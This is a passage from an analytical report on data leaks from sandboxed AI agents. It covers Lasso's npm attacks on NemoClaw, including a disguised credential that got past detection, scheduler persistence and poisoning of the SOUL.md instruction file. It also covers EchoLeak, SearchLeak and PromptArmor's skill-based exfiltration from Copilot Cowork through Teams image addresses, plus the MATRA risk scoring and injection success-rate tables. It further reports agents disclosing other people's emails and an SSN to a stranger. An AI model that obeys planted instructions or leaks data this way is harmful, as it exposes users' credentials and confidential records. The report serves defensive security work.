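The rule is also only as narrow as the program it names. Git does one kind of job, whereas Node.js runs any JavaScript program, including OpenClaw. In the bug report *NemoClaw + Telegram*, a user found that the proxy was blocking OpenClaw's connections because the policy listed OpenClaw but the proxy identified the connecting program as Node.js. Several of NVIDIA's current entries list both. An entry that names Node.js can also cover JavaScript that a stranger wrote.

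### Lasso's two tests

*Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) describes two attacks that Lasso Security, a vendor of AI security products, carried out on an early alpha version of NemoClaw. Both began with npm, the standard tool for installing JavaScript packages. An npm package can include a script that runs automatically during installation.

In the first test, the user asked OpenClaw to build a cryptocurrency price tracker from a GitHub repository that Lasso had prepared. OpenClaw followed the repository's instructions for a routine installation, which started the install script. The script put the contents of OpenClaw's configuration file, which held credentials and API keys in plain text, into a pull request (a proposed change to a project) on Lasso's repository. It used git and GitHub's command-line tool, gh, both of which the default policy allowed to reach GitHub.

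Like the Cowork attacker, Lasso supplied its own credential, so the victim did not need to have set up GitHub access. At first, GitHub detected and revoked the credential, and OpenClaw also detected it and refused to run the script. Lasso then disguised the credential. OpenClaw ran the new version of the script and recognised it as malicious only after it had sent the file.

In the second test, the user suggested an npm package that also belonged to Lasso. Its install script copied itself elsewhere and registered the copy with OpenClaw's scheduler, so the copy would keep running even if the agent deleted the package. The copy then tested which programs could reach which addresses. It found that Node.js could reach Discord and sent recent command history from the sandbox to Lasso's Discord server every few minutes. OpenClaw did not raise an alarm.

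The script also added an instruction to SOUL.md, a file of standing instructions that OpenClaw reads at the start of each session. The added instruction therefore returns in every later session, whereas a planted email affects an agent only while it remains in the prompt. The model also has little basis for rejecting the instruction, because it appears among others that the user is supposed to have approved. Pearl calls this agent configuration poisoning and warns that an attacker could use it to mislead the user about whether the sandbox is secure.

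Lasso had to make four changes by hand before the tests would run.

| What Lasso changed | Why | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed OpenAI's API address | the default policy left it out, so OpenClaw could not use Lasso's OpenAI key | running the agent |
| Allowed Node.js to reach Discord | the Discord entry named no program and did not work | the way out in the second test |
| Allowed Node.js to reach the npm registry | the entry had the wrong location for the program | installing packages |
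| Installed gh | the policy allowed it, but the sandbox did not include it | the way out in the first test |

Pearl lists these changes but does not count them as part of the attack, adding that later versions had already resolved three of the four. Leaving them out is reasonable for the first test, since installing a tool that the policy already permits does not loosen the policy. It is less convincing for the second, because nothing in the sandbox could reach Discord until Lasso opened the route. Pearl argues that any user who wanted Discord would have made the same change, and newer versions make it during setup. Still, only the first test used a route that NVIDIA had opened by default, since users choose whether to open the one to Discord.

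The OpenAI change is also questionable. NVIDIA's current guide lists adding a model provider's address by hand as a mistake, because it bypasses the route that keeps the provider's key outside the sandbox. Pearl regards the missing address as a bug in the alpha. Whoever is right, an attacker gains more from a configuration file if it contains the user's model key.

### What the model did and what the code did

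Neither test required much persuasion. In both, the user pointed the agent to the attacker's code. In the first test, the only planted text the model followed was an instruction to install the project's components, and many JavaScript projects include such an instruction. In the second, the agent installed the package to do what the user had asked.

After that, an ordinary script read the files, sent them out and edited SOUL.md without any input from the model. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn't stop data exfiltration* reports that planted text led the agent itself to rewrite SOUL.md, but in Lasso's own account the script made the change.

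A programmer who ran the same installation in the same sandbox would have lost the same data. Supply-chain attacks like this one, in which an attacker puts malicious code into a component that other people install, are older than language models. Even a model trained to ignore every instruction in a stranger's document could not have stopped the script once it was running. Lasso's tests are therefore weaker evidence about prompt injection than PromptArmor's test of Cowork. They are better evidence about the network rules, which apply to a program in the same way whether a person, a model or another program started it.

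The agent did make things worse in some ways. Pearl notes that OpenClaw can search for a suitable repository by itself, so the user doesn't have to name the malicious one. It installs what it finds with little scrutiny, and its scheduler kept the second script running. Unlike most software, OpenClaw also has a plain-text file, SOUL.md, that an attacker can edit to change how the program behaves from then on.

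### NVIDIA's reply

Lasso reported both attacks to NVIDIA before publishing them. NVIDIA replied that the attacks fell outside its vulnerability disclosure programme because NemoClaw uses OpenShell "specifically for scenarios like the one described", and that the sandbox exists to "limit the impact of prompt injection scenarios". Pearl disagreed, writing that the sandbox had not limited the impact in these cases, because a permitted program carried the data out.

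NVIDIA's reply is right about the rest of the computer. The scripts never left the container, and Pearl told TechTalks that without the container the first attack could have reached the user's whole machine, including browser cookies and cloud credentials. But Pearl is right about the data inside the sandbox, because the keys in the configuration file were as exposed as they would have been with no sandbox.

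NVIDIA had also advertised more than a limited impact. *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026), which NVIDIA published the month before Lasso's post, states without qualification that OpenShell prevents exfiltration. But the company's documentation warns that "each allowed endpoint is a potential data exfiltration path" and that the agent can send files, credentials or conversation history to any host it can reach. Anthropic reached the same view when it began to treat an allowlist entry as a grant of capability. Lasso's results match the documentation's warning, but someone who had read only the promotional page would not have expected them.

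Pearl also told TechTalks that "the sandbox behaved as configured" is a fine defence when the program inside is deterministic, but not when it is an agent whose behaviour depends on everything it reads. This is sound as a general point about agents, but it fits these two tests badly because a deterministic script stole the data in both.

### Were the rules static or just too broad?

Pearl concludes that a static allowlist is "fundamentally insufficient" because it cannot detect what an agent is trying to accomplish. Lasso has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the first test's result has a simpler explanation.

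Mintlify's *Network policies*, a copy of early NemoClaw documentation, shows that the default rule for GitHub let git and gh make any kind of request to any path on the site. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so both tools could write to a stranger's project as easily as to the user's own. Operators may not have known this, because one page of the documentation described limits on GitHub requests that were missing from the policy file. dinuduke reported the mismatch on the project's issue tracker in *Documentation Claims GitHub API Method Restrictions That Don't Exist in Policy YAML*.

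OpenShell can enforce much tighter rules. An example in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* lets an agent read anything through GitHub's API but gives it full write access to only one named repository. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows how to set up access to a specific repository. A rule that confined all writing to the user's own repositories would have blocked the pull request to Lasso's repository. The proxy could enforce this static rule without determining anyone's intent, but the rule would have to be written with some care to cover every interface through which GitHub accepts changes.

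An operator can check a policy for this kind of breadth before using it. *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)* (zredlined, 2026), a pull request from March 2026, proposed a tool that uses formal logic to determine whether data can leave a sandbox under a given policy. The tool traces paths from the files an agent can read to the connections it can write to, much like the table of six flows in the expense example. The project closed the pull request without merging it. For most useful agents, the tool would report that data can leave, but its list of paths would at least show the operator that a GitHub entry covers all of GitHub.

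Narrow rules can't cover every case, however. Some connections can't be inspected. NVIDIA's entry for npm skips inspection because inspecting the traffic would break the connection with a recent version of Node.js. Some tasks, such as contributing to other people's projects, can't be listed in advance. In the expense example, the payroll file and the expense sheet would travel through the same program to the same account at the same address, so no rule about programs, addresses and paths can allow one upload and block the other.

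Pearl is right that static network rules are not enough in general, although a better rule would have stopped the first test. But the expense example lacks a record of where the data came from, and the system can keep one without judging intent.

Pearl's own proposal, as TechTalks describes it, starts with something similar, a check at the network boundary. This check would track which sensitive files the agent had read, and block data derived from a credentials file if it was going to an unrecognised server. When that check could not decide, a second model would compare the outgoing data with the user's original request. Pearl would put these checks only at the network boundary because a leak, unlike a change to a file, cannot be undone. The first check would need refining to stop Lasso's own attacks, since GitHub and Discord were both approved destinations. The second would need to recognise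 sensitive data even when it was disguised, and Lasso had already got a disguised credential past OpenClaw's inspection.

### What NVIDIA has changed since

NVIDIA has narrowed the defaults since the version Lasso tested. According to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, the baseline now excludes GitHub and the chat services, and users must add them if they want them. An older guide, *Security Best Practices*, listed both git and gh in the optional GitHub entry, while the current guide lists only git. On a fresh default installation, the proxy would block the GitHub connection that Lasso's first script needed and prompt the operator about it.

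The handling of model providers' keys has changed less, because NemoClaw's shared route to a model already kept the provider's key outside the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's release notes, since version 0.0.133, new setups that use OpenAI, Anthropic and several other providers give each sandbox its own connection instead. The agent has only a placeholder, which OpenShell replaces with the real key as an approved request leaves the sandbox. Under both arrangements, a stolen configuration file would not contain the provider's key, but neither protects keys that the user puts in the sandbox for other purposes.

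Malicious packages can still run after these changes. The default setup allows npm installations, and NVIDIA warns in its guide that the packages may contain malicious code. Users who add the GitHub entry give the agent read and write access to repositories again.

A newer option, the Personal tier, lets every program in the sandbox connect to almost any address on the two standard web ports, so the rules no longer tie each program to specific destinations for ordinary web traffic. NVIDIA warns that an agent could then send data to any service it can reach without an approval prompt. It recommends the tier only for trusted prompts and data, which rules out agents that read email from strangers.

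NVIDIA has also left the agent's configuration files open to change. Pearl told TechTalks that locking SOUL.md would be safer, but that users want an agent that can revise its own instructions when they ask. In its guide, NVIDIA tells operators not to treat these files as a security boundary, to watch for unexpected changes, and to recreate the sandbox from trusted inputs after a suspected attack. An ordinary rebuild may not be enough, because since version 0.0.131 it has carried over the agent's whole home folder and workspace, presumably including any altered SOUL.md.

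## Microsoft Copilot Cowork: a leak through messages to the user's own inbox

In the tests of Claude Cowork and NemoClaw, a program inside the sandbox opened the connection that carried the data out. An agent can also leak data without contacting an outside server itself, by writing something that another program will display. Researchers have demonstrated this several times in Microsoft's office products, where the user's browser, mail program or chat program displays what the agent has written. That program runs outside any sandbox around the agent.

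### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a person's work email, chats and files. It searches this material for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Anyone can email an employee, so the passages may include a stranger's text. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak confidential data. The firm named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

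Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack step by step in *EchoLeak*, a case study that draws on Aim's own account. The attacker sends an email, which the victim does not need to open. When the victim later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model follows the instructions planted in the email. Its answer includes an image from an outside server, with confidential details written into the image's address. To display the answer, the victim's app requests the image, which sends those details to the attacker's server even if no image comes back.

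An ordinary link can carry data in the same way, but only if somebody clicks on it, whereas the app loads images automatically. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier link-based flaw in the same product, where an email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and put it in a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

Microsoft had put three defences in the way of such a leak, and Aim's email got past all of them.

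| Defence | What it was for | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | spotting emails that try to instruct Copilot | the email read like a request to a human colleague |
| Link filter | removing outside links from Copilot's answers | it missed one way of writing a link |
| Image allowlist in the browser | loading images only from approved addresses | an approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch content from other addresses |

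The allowlist failed for much the same reason as Claude Cowork's did. Microsoft had approved one of its own services, and the approval covered everything that service could do.

Reddy and Gujral also note that Copilot could not send email on its own. The data left when an app displayed the answer, so anyone checking Copilot's list of tools for a way to send data out would have found no obvious one.

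Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Gruss, of Aim, told Fortune (2025) that this was very long, and that it was partly because the problem was so new that the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about it. Microsoft tried a fix in April, but it was not enough, and in May the company found further problems. It then completed the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and announced the flaw on 11 June. It knew of no attack on a customer. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some links and images from incoming outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. Excluding these messages removes the source of the attack, but Copilot then can't use a client's email to answer a user's question about that client.

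Sources differ on how serious and how new EchoLeak was. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused a concrete data leak in a production system. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, considered it an extended variant of attacks already known from a dozen products. The 2024 flaw supports Willison's view, since an email could already get data out of Copilot then, but only if the victim clicked.

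### Copilot Cowork and its permissions

Microsoft began previewing a more capable agent, Copilot Cowork, on 30 March 2026. It shares the name "Cowork" with Anthropic's product and runs mostly on that company's Claude models. It can send email, post in Teams (Microsoft's workplace chat program), edit documents and search a whole organisation's files. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), a guide for administrators, explains that the agent runs in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud.

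The agent acts with the user's own Microsoft permissions, so it can read almost anything the user can. PromptArmor warns that this is often more than anyone intended, because people keep access to old teams and some sites are open to everyone in the company. An agent searching for relevant documents can read those sites even if the user never visits them.

### How three features combined

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) describes a test in which Copilot Cowork leaked files to an attacker. The user uploads a skill found online, as in the firm's January test of Claude Cowork, and the skill contains planted instructions. When the user asks for a review of the week's work, the agent loads the skill, collects links to the user's recent files and sends the user a Teams message. The message contains external images whose addresses include those links. When the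 user opens the message, Teams requests the images, which sends the links to the attacker, who then downloads the files.

Three features made this possible, and each has an ordinary use.

Copilot Cowork normally asks for approval before it sends an email or posts in Teams, but it sent messages to the user immediately, without asking. This exception is useful for scheduled tasks. One of Microsoft's own sample requests is for a daily briefing at nine every morning, which wouldn't be much use if it had to wait for approval. Sending users a summary of their own files also seems to disclose nothing to anyone.

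Teams and Outlook loaded external images when the user opened a message, a feature newsletters depend on for their pictures. PromptArmor compares the problem to one it studied earlier in link previews. To show a preview, a chat program contacts the linked site, which can send data there before anyone clicks.

The agent could also obtain "pre-authenticated" download links, which let anyone who has them download a file without signing in. These links make it easy for one program to pass a file to another. They resemble Hardy's capability tokens, but they are plain text, so a misled agent can copy one into a message, and any stranger who receives it can download the file.

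The download links greatly increased how much data could leak. An image's address has room for an email's subject line or a few figures, but hardly for a spreadsheet, while a short link lets the attacker download the entire document. A link would also be harder for a filter to catch, since a program searching outgoing messages for account numbers would find none in it.

Teams sent the links to the attacker from the user's side, and the attacker then fetched the files from Microsoft's storage. Neither transfer used the sandbox's network connection. The agent had contacted only Microsoft's services, as it was supposed to, so even an egress allowlist with no outside addresses would not have stopped the leak.

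The user had no safe way to check the message either. Copilot Cowork's task record showed that it had posted to Teams but not what the message contained, even when PromptArmor expanded the entry. The user could read the message only by opening it in Teams, and opening it sent the links.

### Five trials out of five

PromptArmor reports that the attack succeeded in all five of its trials. The company first left the model setting on automatic, which switched between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the more advanced Claude Opus 4.7. It then selected Opus 4.7 directly, and the same planted text worked again. Opus leaked more files because it searched more thoroughly for recent documents. It leaked the files in the usual folders that the automatic setting had found, and also every file from that week's earlier Copilot Cowork sessions.

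The planted instructions took up five lines of an 81-line skill. PromptArmor says that the user's exact wording made no difference, as long as the agent loaded the skill.

Five trials are too few to establish a success rate. An attack that works half the time would still succeed in all five about 3% of the time. As in January, PromptArmor planted the text in a skill, and the same text in a stranger's email might fail more often. PromptArmor sells monitoring for such risks, but it describes the behaviour specifically enough for others to check. The test is good evidence that data could leak this way and that Opus 4.7 could not be relied on to refuse.

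### The approval rule on paper

Microsoft's documentation did not mention the exception for messages to oneself. Its preview guide said that Copilot Cowork "asks for your permission before taking sensitive actions", and gave sending an email and posting in Teams as examples. In a separate set of answers for customers, Microsoft said the agent doesn't take sensitive actions without explicit consent. PromptArmor found that the agent did post without consent, and that users had no setting to change this.

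Microsoft's *Application card*, a document about the product's intended uses and risks, calls approval the "primary safety mechanism" and states that it prevents any irreversible action without consent. Even if a note to oneself arguably isn't a sensitive action, the leak it caused here is irreversible, and the agent needed no consent to send the note.

Microsoft's testing, as described in the application card, could also have missed the problem because it checked whether someone could manipulate the agent into emailing unintended recipients, acting without proper approval or exceeding its permissions. In PromptArmor's test, the message went to the intended recipient, the product's rules required no approval, and the user was entitled to read every file. The data leaked after the recipient opened the message, so checking for unintended recipients would not have detected it.

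An approval prompt would have given the user a chance to stop the message, but perhaps not a good one. The user had asked for a weekly review, so a message containing a review would look normal, and people who see many prompts tend to approve them without much thought. Microsoft also lets users choose "Don't ask again" for similar actions during a conversation. PromptArmor advises organisations to prohibit that choice for actions such as sending email.

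In June 2026, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* still said that sending email needed approval and mentioned no exceptions. By August, Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026) listed "actions involving other people, such as sending emails or messages" among those that need approval. A message to oneself involves no other people, so the August wording would fit the behaviour that PromptArmor found, but it does not state that Cowork can send such messages without approval.

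### Tasks that run while nobody is watching

Copilot Cowork can also run a request on a schedule. PromptArmor points out that a weekly review is the kind of job people would automate, and that a planted instruction could then take effect at every run, with nobody there to stop it. Skills make this worse because the agent looks for them in a folder in the user's cloud storage at the start of each conversation, so a bad skill stays available until someone removes it, much like the altered SOUL.md file in the NemoClaw test.

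Schedules also weaken approval. According to Microsoft's August page, the agent may collect the approvals for a recurring task during setup, so that the task can run unattended later. The user then approves the action before the agent has read the material for later runs, which may include emails that arrive months after setup.

The inputs to such tasks often come from strangers. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes a conference demonstration about poisoned skills in Copilot Cowork. In the demonstration's example, a finance chief has the agent summarise ten newsletters from a private Gmail account every morning, without the IT department knowing. Outsiders write all ten newsletters, and the same agent can read the company's financial files.

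Microsoft, like Anthropic, advises users to monitor tasks closely, which they can't do for a task that runs while they are away.

### Blocking downloads

PromptArmor's main advice is to reduce what users, and therefore their agents, can access. This limits how much data an attack can leak, and companies have other reasons to do it. But it can't protect the files people need for their work, which are likely to include the ones an attacker wants.

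For these files, PromptArmor suggests a setting that blocks downloads. It can apply to files with a particular sensitivity label or to a whole site in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. The agent can still read a protected file and use it in its answers, but it can't get a download link to leak.

The setting applies to people as well as to the agent. Users can open protected files only in a browser, not in the Word or Excel apps, and can't download, print or synchronise them. If the company in the expense example protected its payroll file this way, the payroll staff could no longer work on it in desktop Excel. That may be acceptable for a few very sensitive documents, but few companies could apply the setting to everything an agent can read.

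Blocking downloads also removes only one of the three features. The agent can still send the user a message with outside images, and EchoLeak showed that an image's address can leak confidential text without a download link. A narrower change would be for Outlook and Teams to block outside images in messages written by an agent, since a weekly review rarely needs a picture from an unknown server. Microsoft would have to build that change, whereas administrators can block downloads themselves.

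### Microsoft's response and the product since

Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly to the test. PromptArmor's post contains no statement from the company and no report of a fix. PromptArmor says it published because it considers the leak a risk of the product's design rather than a specific bug, and users should know they are accepting that risk. Willison (2026) drew attention to the test on 26 May in a short post with the same title as PromptArmor's. He wrote that keeping agents from helping attackers take data out is still the biggest challenge in designing them.

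Microsoft did respond to a different problem. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a flaw that let code inside the sandbox communicate with outside servers despite the network block. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated it. That flaw broke a rule of the sandbox, so Microsoft had a specific fault to fix, whereas for the leak through Teams it would first have to decide which of three useful features to restrict.

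Copilot Cowork left preview on 16 June 2026. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) states that more than half of the Fortune 500 were already using it. The agent is off until an administrator enables it. At release it ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, so the result for Opus 4.7 may not hold for the current product. Microsoft listed audit logs as available and data loss prevention, which checks content for sensitive information, as "coming soon".

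Since the test, the product has gained the ability to use the Edge browser on the user's own computer, on sites where the user is already signed in. Microsoft also lets people share skills with colleagues, and whenever the owner edits a skill, everyone who has it receives the new version. Microsoft does not validate skills that users write, so any review is left to the organisation. By August Microsoft was also offering a preview for personal accounts, with a warning that malicious hidden instructions can deceive the agent. In the same notice, Microsoft tells users, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf."

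### Outside content as a recurring route

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), published weeks after PromptArmor's test, describes a since-fixed flaw that the security firm Varonis found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. One click on a link to Microsoft's own site made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. The browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing, before a filter could make it harmless. The request went to Microsoft's search engine Bing, which was on the image allowlist, and Bing passed it on to the attacker's server.

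On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed no click. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells security products. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that data left through an image address, a saved file link and code. It adds that a documented sandbox block on outgoing traffic failed, so displayed content was not the only weakness. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that the same team had found a similar flaw a year earlier, and quotes the team's verdict that "too little progress has been made".

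Microsoft has fixed each reported flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but more than a year after the EchoLeak fix, data could again leak through an image address, among other routes. Taler recommends cleaning an answer as it is displayed instead of after the model has finished writing it. Taler also advises treating any allowlisted site that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible route for leaks, which would cover both the Teams service in EchoLeak and Bing in SearchLeak. Amazon made a simpler change when researchers found a leak through links in its business assistant, Amazon Q. According to *Trust No AI*, it stopped making links clickable. This closes that route without anyone having to judge which addresses are safe, but it is less convenient for users. OpenAI has tried to keep links and images in ChatGPT by checking their addresses first.

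## OpenClaw with an email account: what remains when the container has no network

Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft each closed a route for leaking data after researchers had demonstrated it. Someone who runs an agent can also list the possible routes beforehand and work out which ones a given control would close. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this and applies it to a small business that lets OpenClaw answer customer email. Under its scoring, cutting OpenClaw's container off from the network does not lower the risk that one customer steals other customers' records.

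### A booking service and a malicious customer

The business is fictional, but the researchers based the scenario on OpenClaw's documented features and default settings. A solo developer sells an online booking service and runs OpenClaw on their workstation. They give the agent instructions through Telegram, and an email plug-in lets it read and answer support messages. The agent can also run shell commands, use a browser and query the live database, which holds every customer's details, bookings and invoices. The database password is in a file in the agent's working folder.

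The attacker is a customer and needs no special access, because the business invites customers to write in. The attacker sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. When the agent processes the email, the instructions lead it to look up other customers' records and send them out. The researchers identify nine possible harms for the business, including this theft, and rate the impact of eight as high.

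### How the scoring works

The method adapts a guide to risk assessment from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The analyst works backwards from the harm by drawing an attack tree, a diagram with the harm at its root. The next level lists the attacker's objectives. The attacker must achieve all of them, which here means both misleading the model and getting the data out. Under each objective the analyst lists techniques, and under each technique the specific routes available in this system. The attacker needs only one working route for each objective.

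Every route gets two ratings, each low, moderate or high. The first compares the attacker's skill with the skill the route requires. The second estimates how likely the route is to work against the existing controls. A lookup table then combines the two into an overall likelihood. For example, a route that requires moderate skill gets a moderate first rating if the attacker is an unskilled customer. Its overall likelihood is then high if nothing blocks the route and low if a control blocks it well.

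With low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, the rest is arithmetic:

Likelihood = the lower of (highest score for misleading the model) and (highest score for getting data out)

Risk = Likelihood × Impact

Each objective gets the score of its highest-scoring route, because an attacker will take the easiest one. The whole attack then gets the lower of the two objectives' scores, because the attacker has to achieve both and is limited by the harder one. The researchers rate the impact of this theft as 3 because leaking customers' personal data has regulatory consequences.

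| | No sandbox | Container without network | Container, recipient list and link cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading the model by email | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Getting data out: web request from a shell command | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Getting data out: email from the agent | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Getting data out: image in a Telegram reply | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Getting data out: link in a Telegram reply | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Risk** | **9** | **9** | **3** |

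Without a sandbox, the best way out and the injection both score 3, so the likelihood is 3 and the risk is 3 × 3 = 9, the maximum. Removing the container's network lowers the score of the first way out to 1, but the risk stays at 9 because the agent can still send an email or put data into the address of an image that Telegram loads automatically, and the highest score is still 3. The third column shows the effect of adding a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removes links from the agent's replies. Every way out now scores 1, so the likelihood, which is the lower of the injection score and the best way out, falls to 1. The risk is then 1 × 3 = 3, which the researchers call moderate.

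The first row never changes, because the agent's job is to read what customers send. The developer can't block that route without shutting down the support desk.

By the same rule, the risk stays at 9 if the developer adopts the container and the recipient list but doesn't clean links, because the image route remains open. It also stays at 9 with the list and link cleaning but no container, because of the shell command. The container is therefore worth having, although it doesn't lower the score until the other two controls are in place.

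### Tools that run outside the container

The container makes so little difference because it holds only part of OpenClaw. A long-running program called the gateway connects the model to its chat channels and tools, and it always stays on the real computer, according to the *Sandboxing* page of OpenClaw's documentation. The sandbox is off by default. When an operator turns it on, it covers the tools that run commands and read or edit files, and its containers have no network unless the operator adds one. A developer who enables the sandbox and changes nothing else therefore gets roughly the setup in the second column.

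The tool that sends messages runs on the gateway, outside the container. The agent's ordinary Telegram replies also go out from the gateway, because the agent needs a network connection to answer anyone. When the container has no network, the shell has no connection, but the agent can still send messages.

Van hamme and colleagues also place the browser outside the container. OpenClaw can run the browser in a separate container, but that container gets its own network because a browser needs one. Operators can also exempt a tool from the sandbox, and its commands then run on the real computer.

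It is unclear from the second column how the agent reaches the database. The agent queries it with shell commands that run inside the container, and a container with no network normally can't reach a database outside it. The sandbox's default settings also hide the working folder that contains the password. Van hamme and colleagues assume that "the database must remain accessible for the tool to function", but they don't describe the exception that the developer would have to make. Without an exception, the database would be quite well protected, but the agent couldn't look up a booking. The mailbox, which contains other customers' messages, would still be exposed.

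### Who is on the recipient list?

A recipient list is an egress allowlist for email. Van hamme and colleagues do not specify who should be on it, which matters when the attacker is a customer. If the list includes customers, the agent can send the stolen records in a reply to the attacker, whose address is approved. Claude Cowork's allowlist failed in a similar way, by approving a service where the attacker had an account. If the list excludes customers, the agent can draft replies to them, but a person has to send those replies.

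So the score of 1 for the email route looks right for the second kind of list but too low for the first. The developer wants a rule that each customer may receive only their own records, which a list of addresses can't express.

Agents sometimes hand over emails to the people they correspond with, even without hidden instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, ran each agent in an isolated virtual machine, and had twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. One researcher, who did not own the agent he was writing to, told it he was short of time and asked for a list of recent emails. It gave him 124 records with senders and subjects, and then the full text of nine messages that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but disclosed it, along with a bank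 account number, when the researcher asked for the text of the emails instead. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The study was exploratory and reports selected cases, so it gives no success rate, but the virtual machines did not prevent these disclosures.

Van hamme and colleagues propose a filter that removes or rewrites any web address carrying encoded data before a reply reaches Telegram. Such a filter can miss an address, as Microsoft's did in EchoLeak.

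The researchers also give ordinary links a 2 instead of a 3 because someone has to click them. But link previews remove the need for a click, and PromptArmor lists OpenClaw with Telegram as exposed by default. Where previews are on, links should also score 3, and a filter that handled only images would leave the total at 9. Removing every outside link and image would close both routes.

### A read-only database

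Another of the nine harms needs no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a database command that doesn't check whether a booking is unpaid, so it cancels every old booking, including paid ones. Customers get cancellation notices, and the payment program starts trying to refund them.

The two objectives here become two things that must both go wrong. The model has to make such a mistake, which the researchers rate as moderate (2), and the mistake has to take effect, which they rate as high (3) because the agent can change anything in the database. The lower score, 2, multiplied by an impact of 3 gives a risk of 6. If the developer gives the agent a read-only database account, the second score falls to 1 and the risk falls to 3.

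One control is enough in this case because every route to the harm passes through the database, which rejects the change no matter what the model writes. In the theft scenario, the records can leave by several routes, with no single point common to all of them. A read-only account wouldn't prevent the theft either, because stealing the records only requires reading them.

The account would also refuse the correct version of the command, so the developer would have to cancel the bookings personally. The researchers also suggest a milder control, in which a person confirms each change before it becomes permanent. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) sorts 543 suggestions from Reddit discussions of OpenClaw into seven strategies, one of which is to give an agent no more access than its job requires.

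The figure of 6 is probably a little high by the study's ratings. Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental damage to the database as moderate, but their method gives each harm the highest impact rating from any cause, including a deliberate attack. With the rating for accidents, the risk would fall from 4 to 2.

### Expert scores and combined routes

The scores are expert judgements, and nobody attacked the booking service to check them. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest calibrating the scores with test results. The scores also rank the risks only roughly. A risk of 9 is worse than a risk of 3, but not necessarily three times as likely or damaging.

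The researchers warn that taking the highest and lowest scores may underestimate the risk when several moderate routes exist side by side. If three ways out each work 30% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but the rule would use 30%. Taking the lowest score across objectives can also overestimate the risk. If misleading the model and getting the data out each succeed half the time, independently, both succeed only a quarter of the time, but the rule would use a half.

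The researchers recommend also looking at all the open routes together to catch the first kind of error. Seen that way, the container does help by itself, because it closes one of the four routes out.

### Measured rates for OpenClaw and its relatives

Tests on running agents give some idea of whether a score of 3 for injection is reasonable. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu et al., 2026) used 406 tasks to test OpenClaw, NVIDIA's NemoClaw and SeClaw, a variant of OpenClaw with extra defences and fewer features. Each agent ran with five models. For every task, the researchers started a fresh container with the real agent software, a simulated set of Google services and fake passwords that each contained a unique marker. A program then searched nine places for the markers, including outgoing messages and the agent's reply, memory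 and logs.

In 100 of the tasks, the user asks the agent to work with a document in which someone has planted instructions. These injection tasks are of five kinds, with 20 of each. In three kinds, the planted text reverses a decision, changes the target of an action, or makes the agent take the wrong branch of a conditional instruction. In the fourth, the agent emails a draft that the user wanted saved for later. Only the fifth involves stealing data, by getting the agent to put passwords in an outgoing reply.

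Another 146 tasks test whether private data crosses a boundary it shouldn't. In 22 of these, which involve no attacker, the user asks the agent to send or upload material through a Google service, and it contains passwords the agent should leave out. In 26 others, an incoming message pushes the agent to reveal the passwords.

The table gives the attack success rate, the share of tasks in which the agent did what it should not have. The main results combine all 146 leak tasks into a single rate.

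| Model | Injection: OpenClaw | Injection: NemoClaw | Injection: SeClaw | Leaks: OpenClaw | Leaks: NemoClaw | Leaks: SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 65% | 63% | 32% | 60% | 64% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 67% | 26% | 68% | 66% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 62% | 73% | 45% | 46% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 49% | 71% | 32% | 32% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 17% | 23% | 8% | 5% | 17% |

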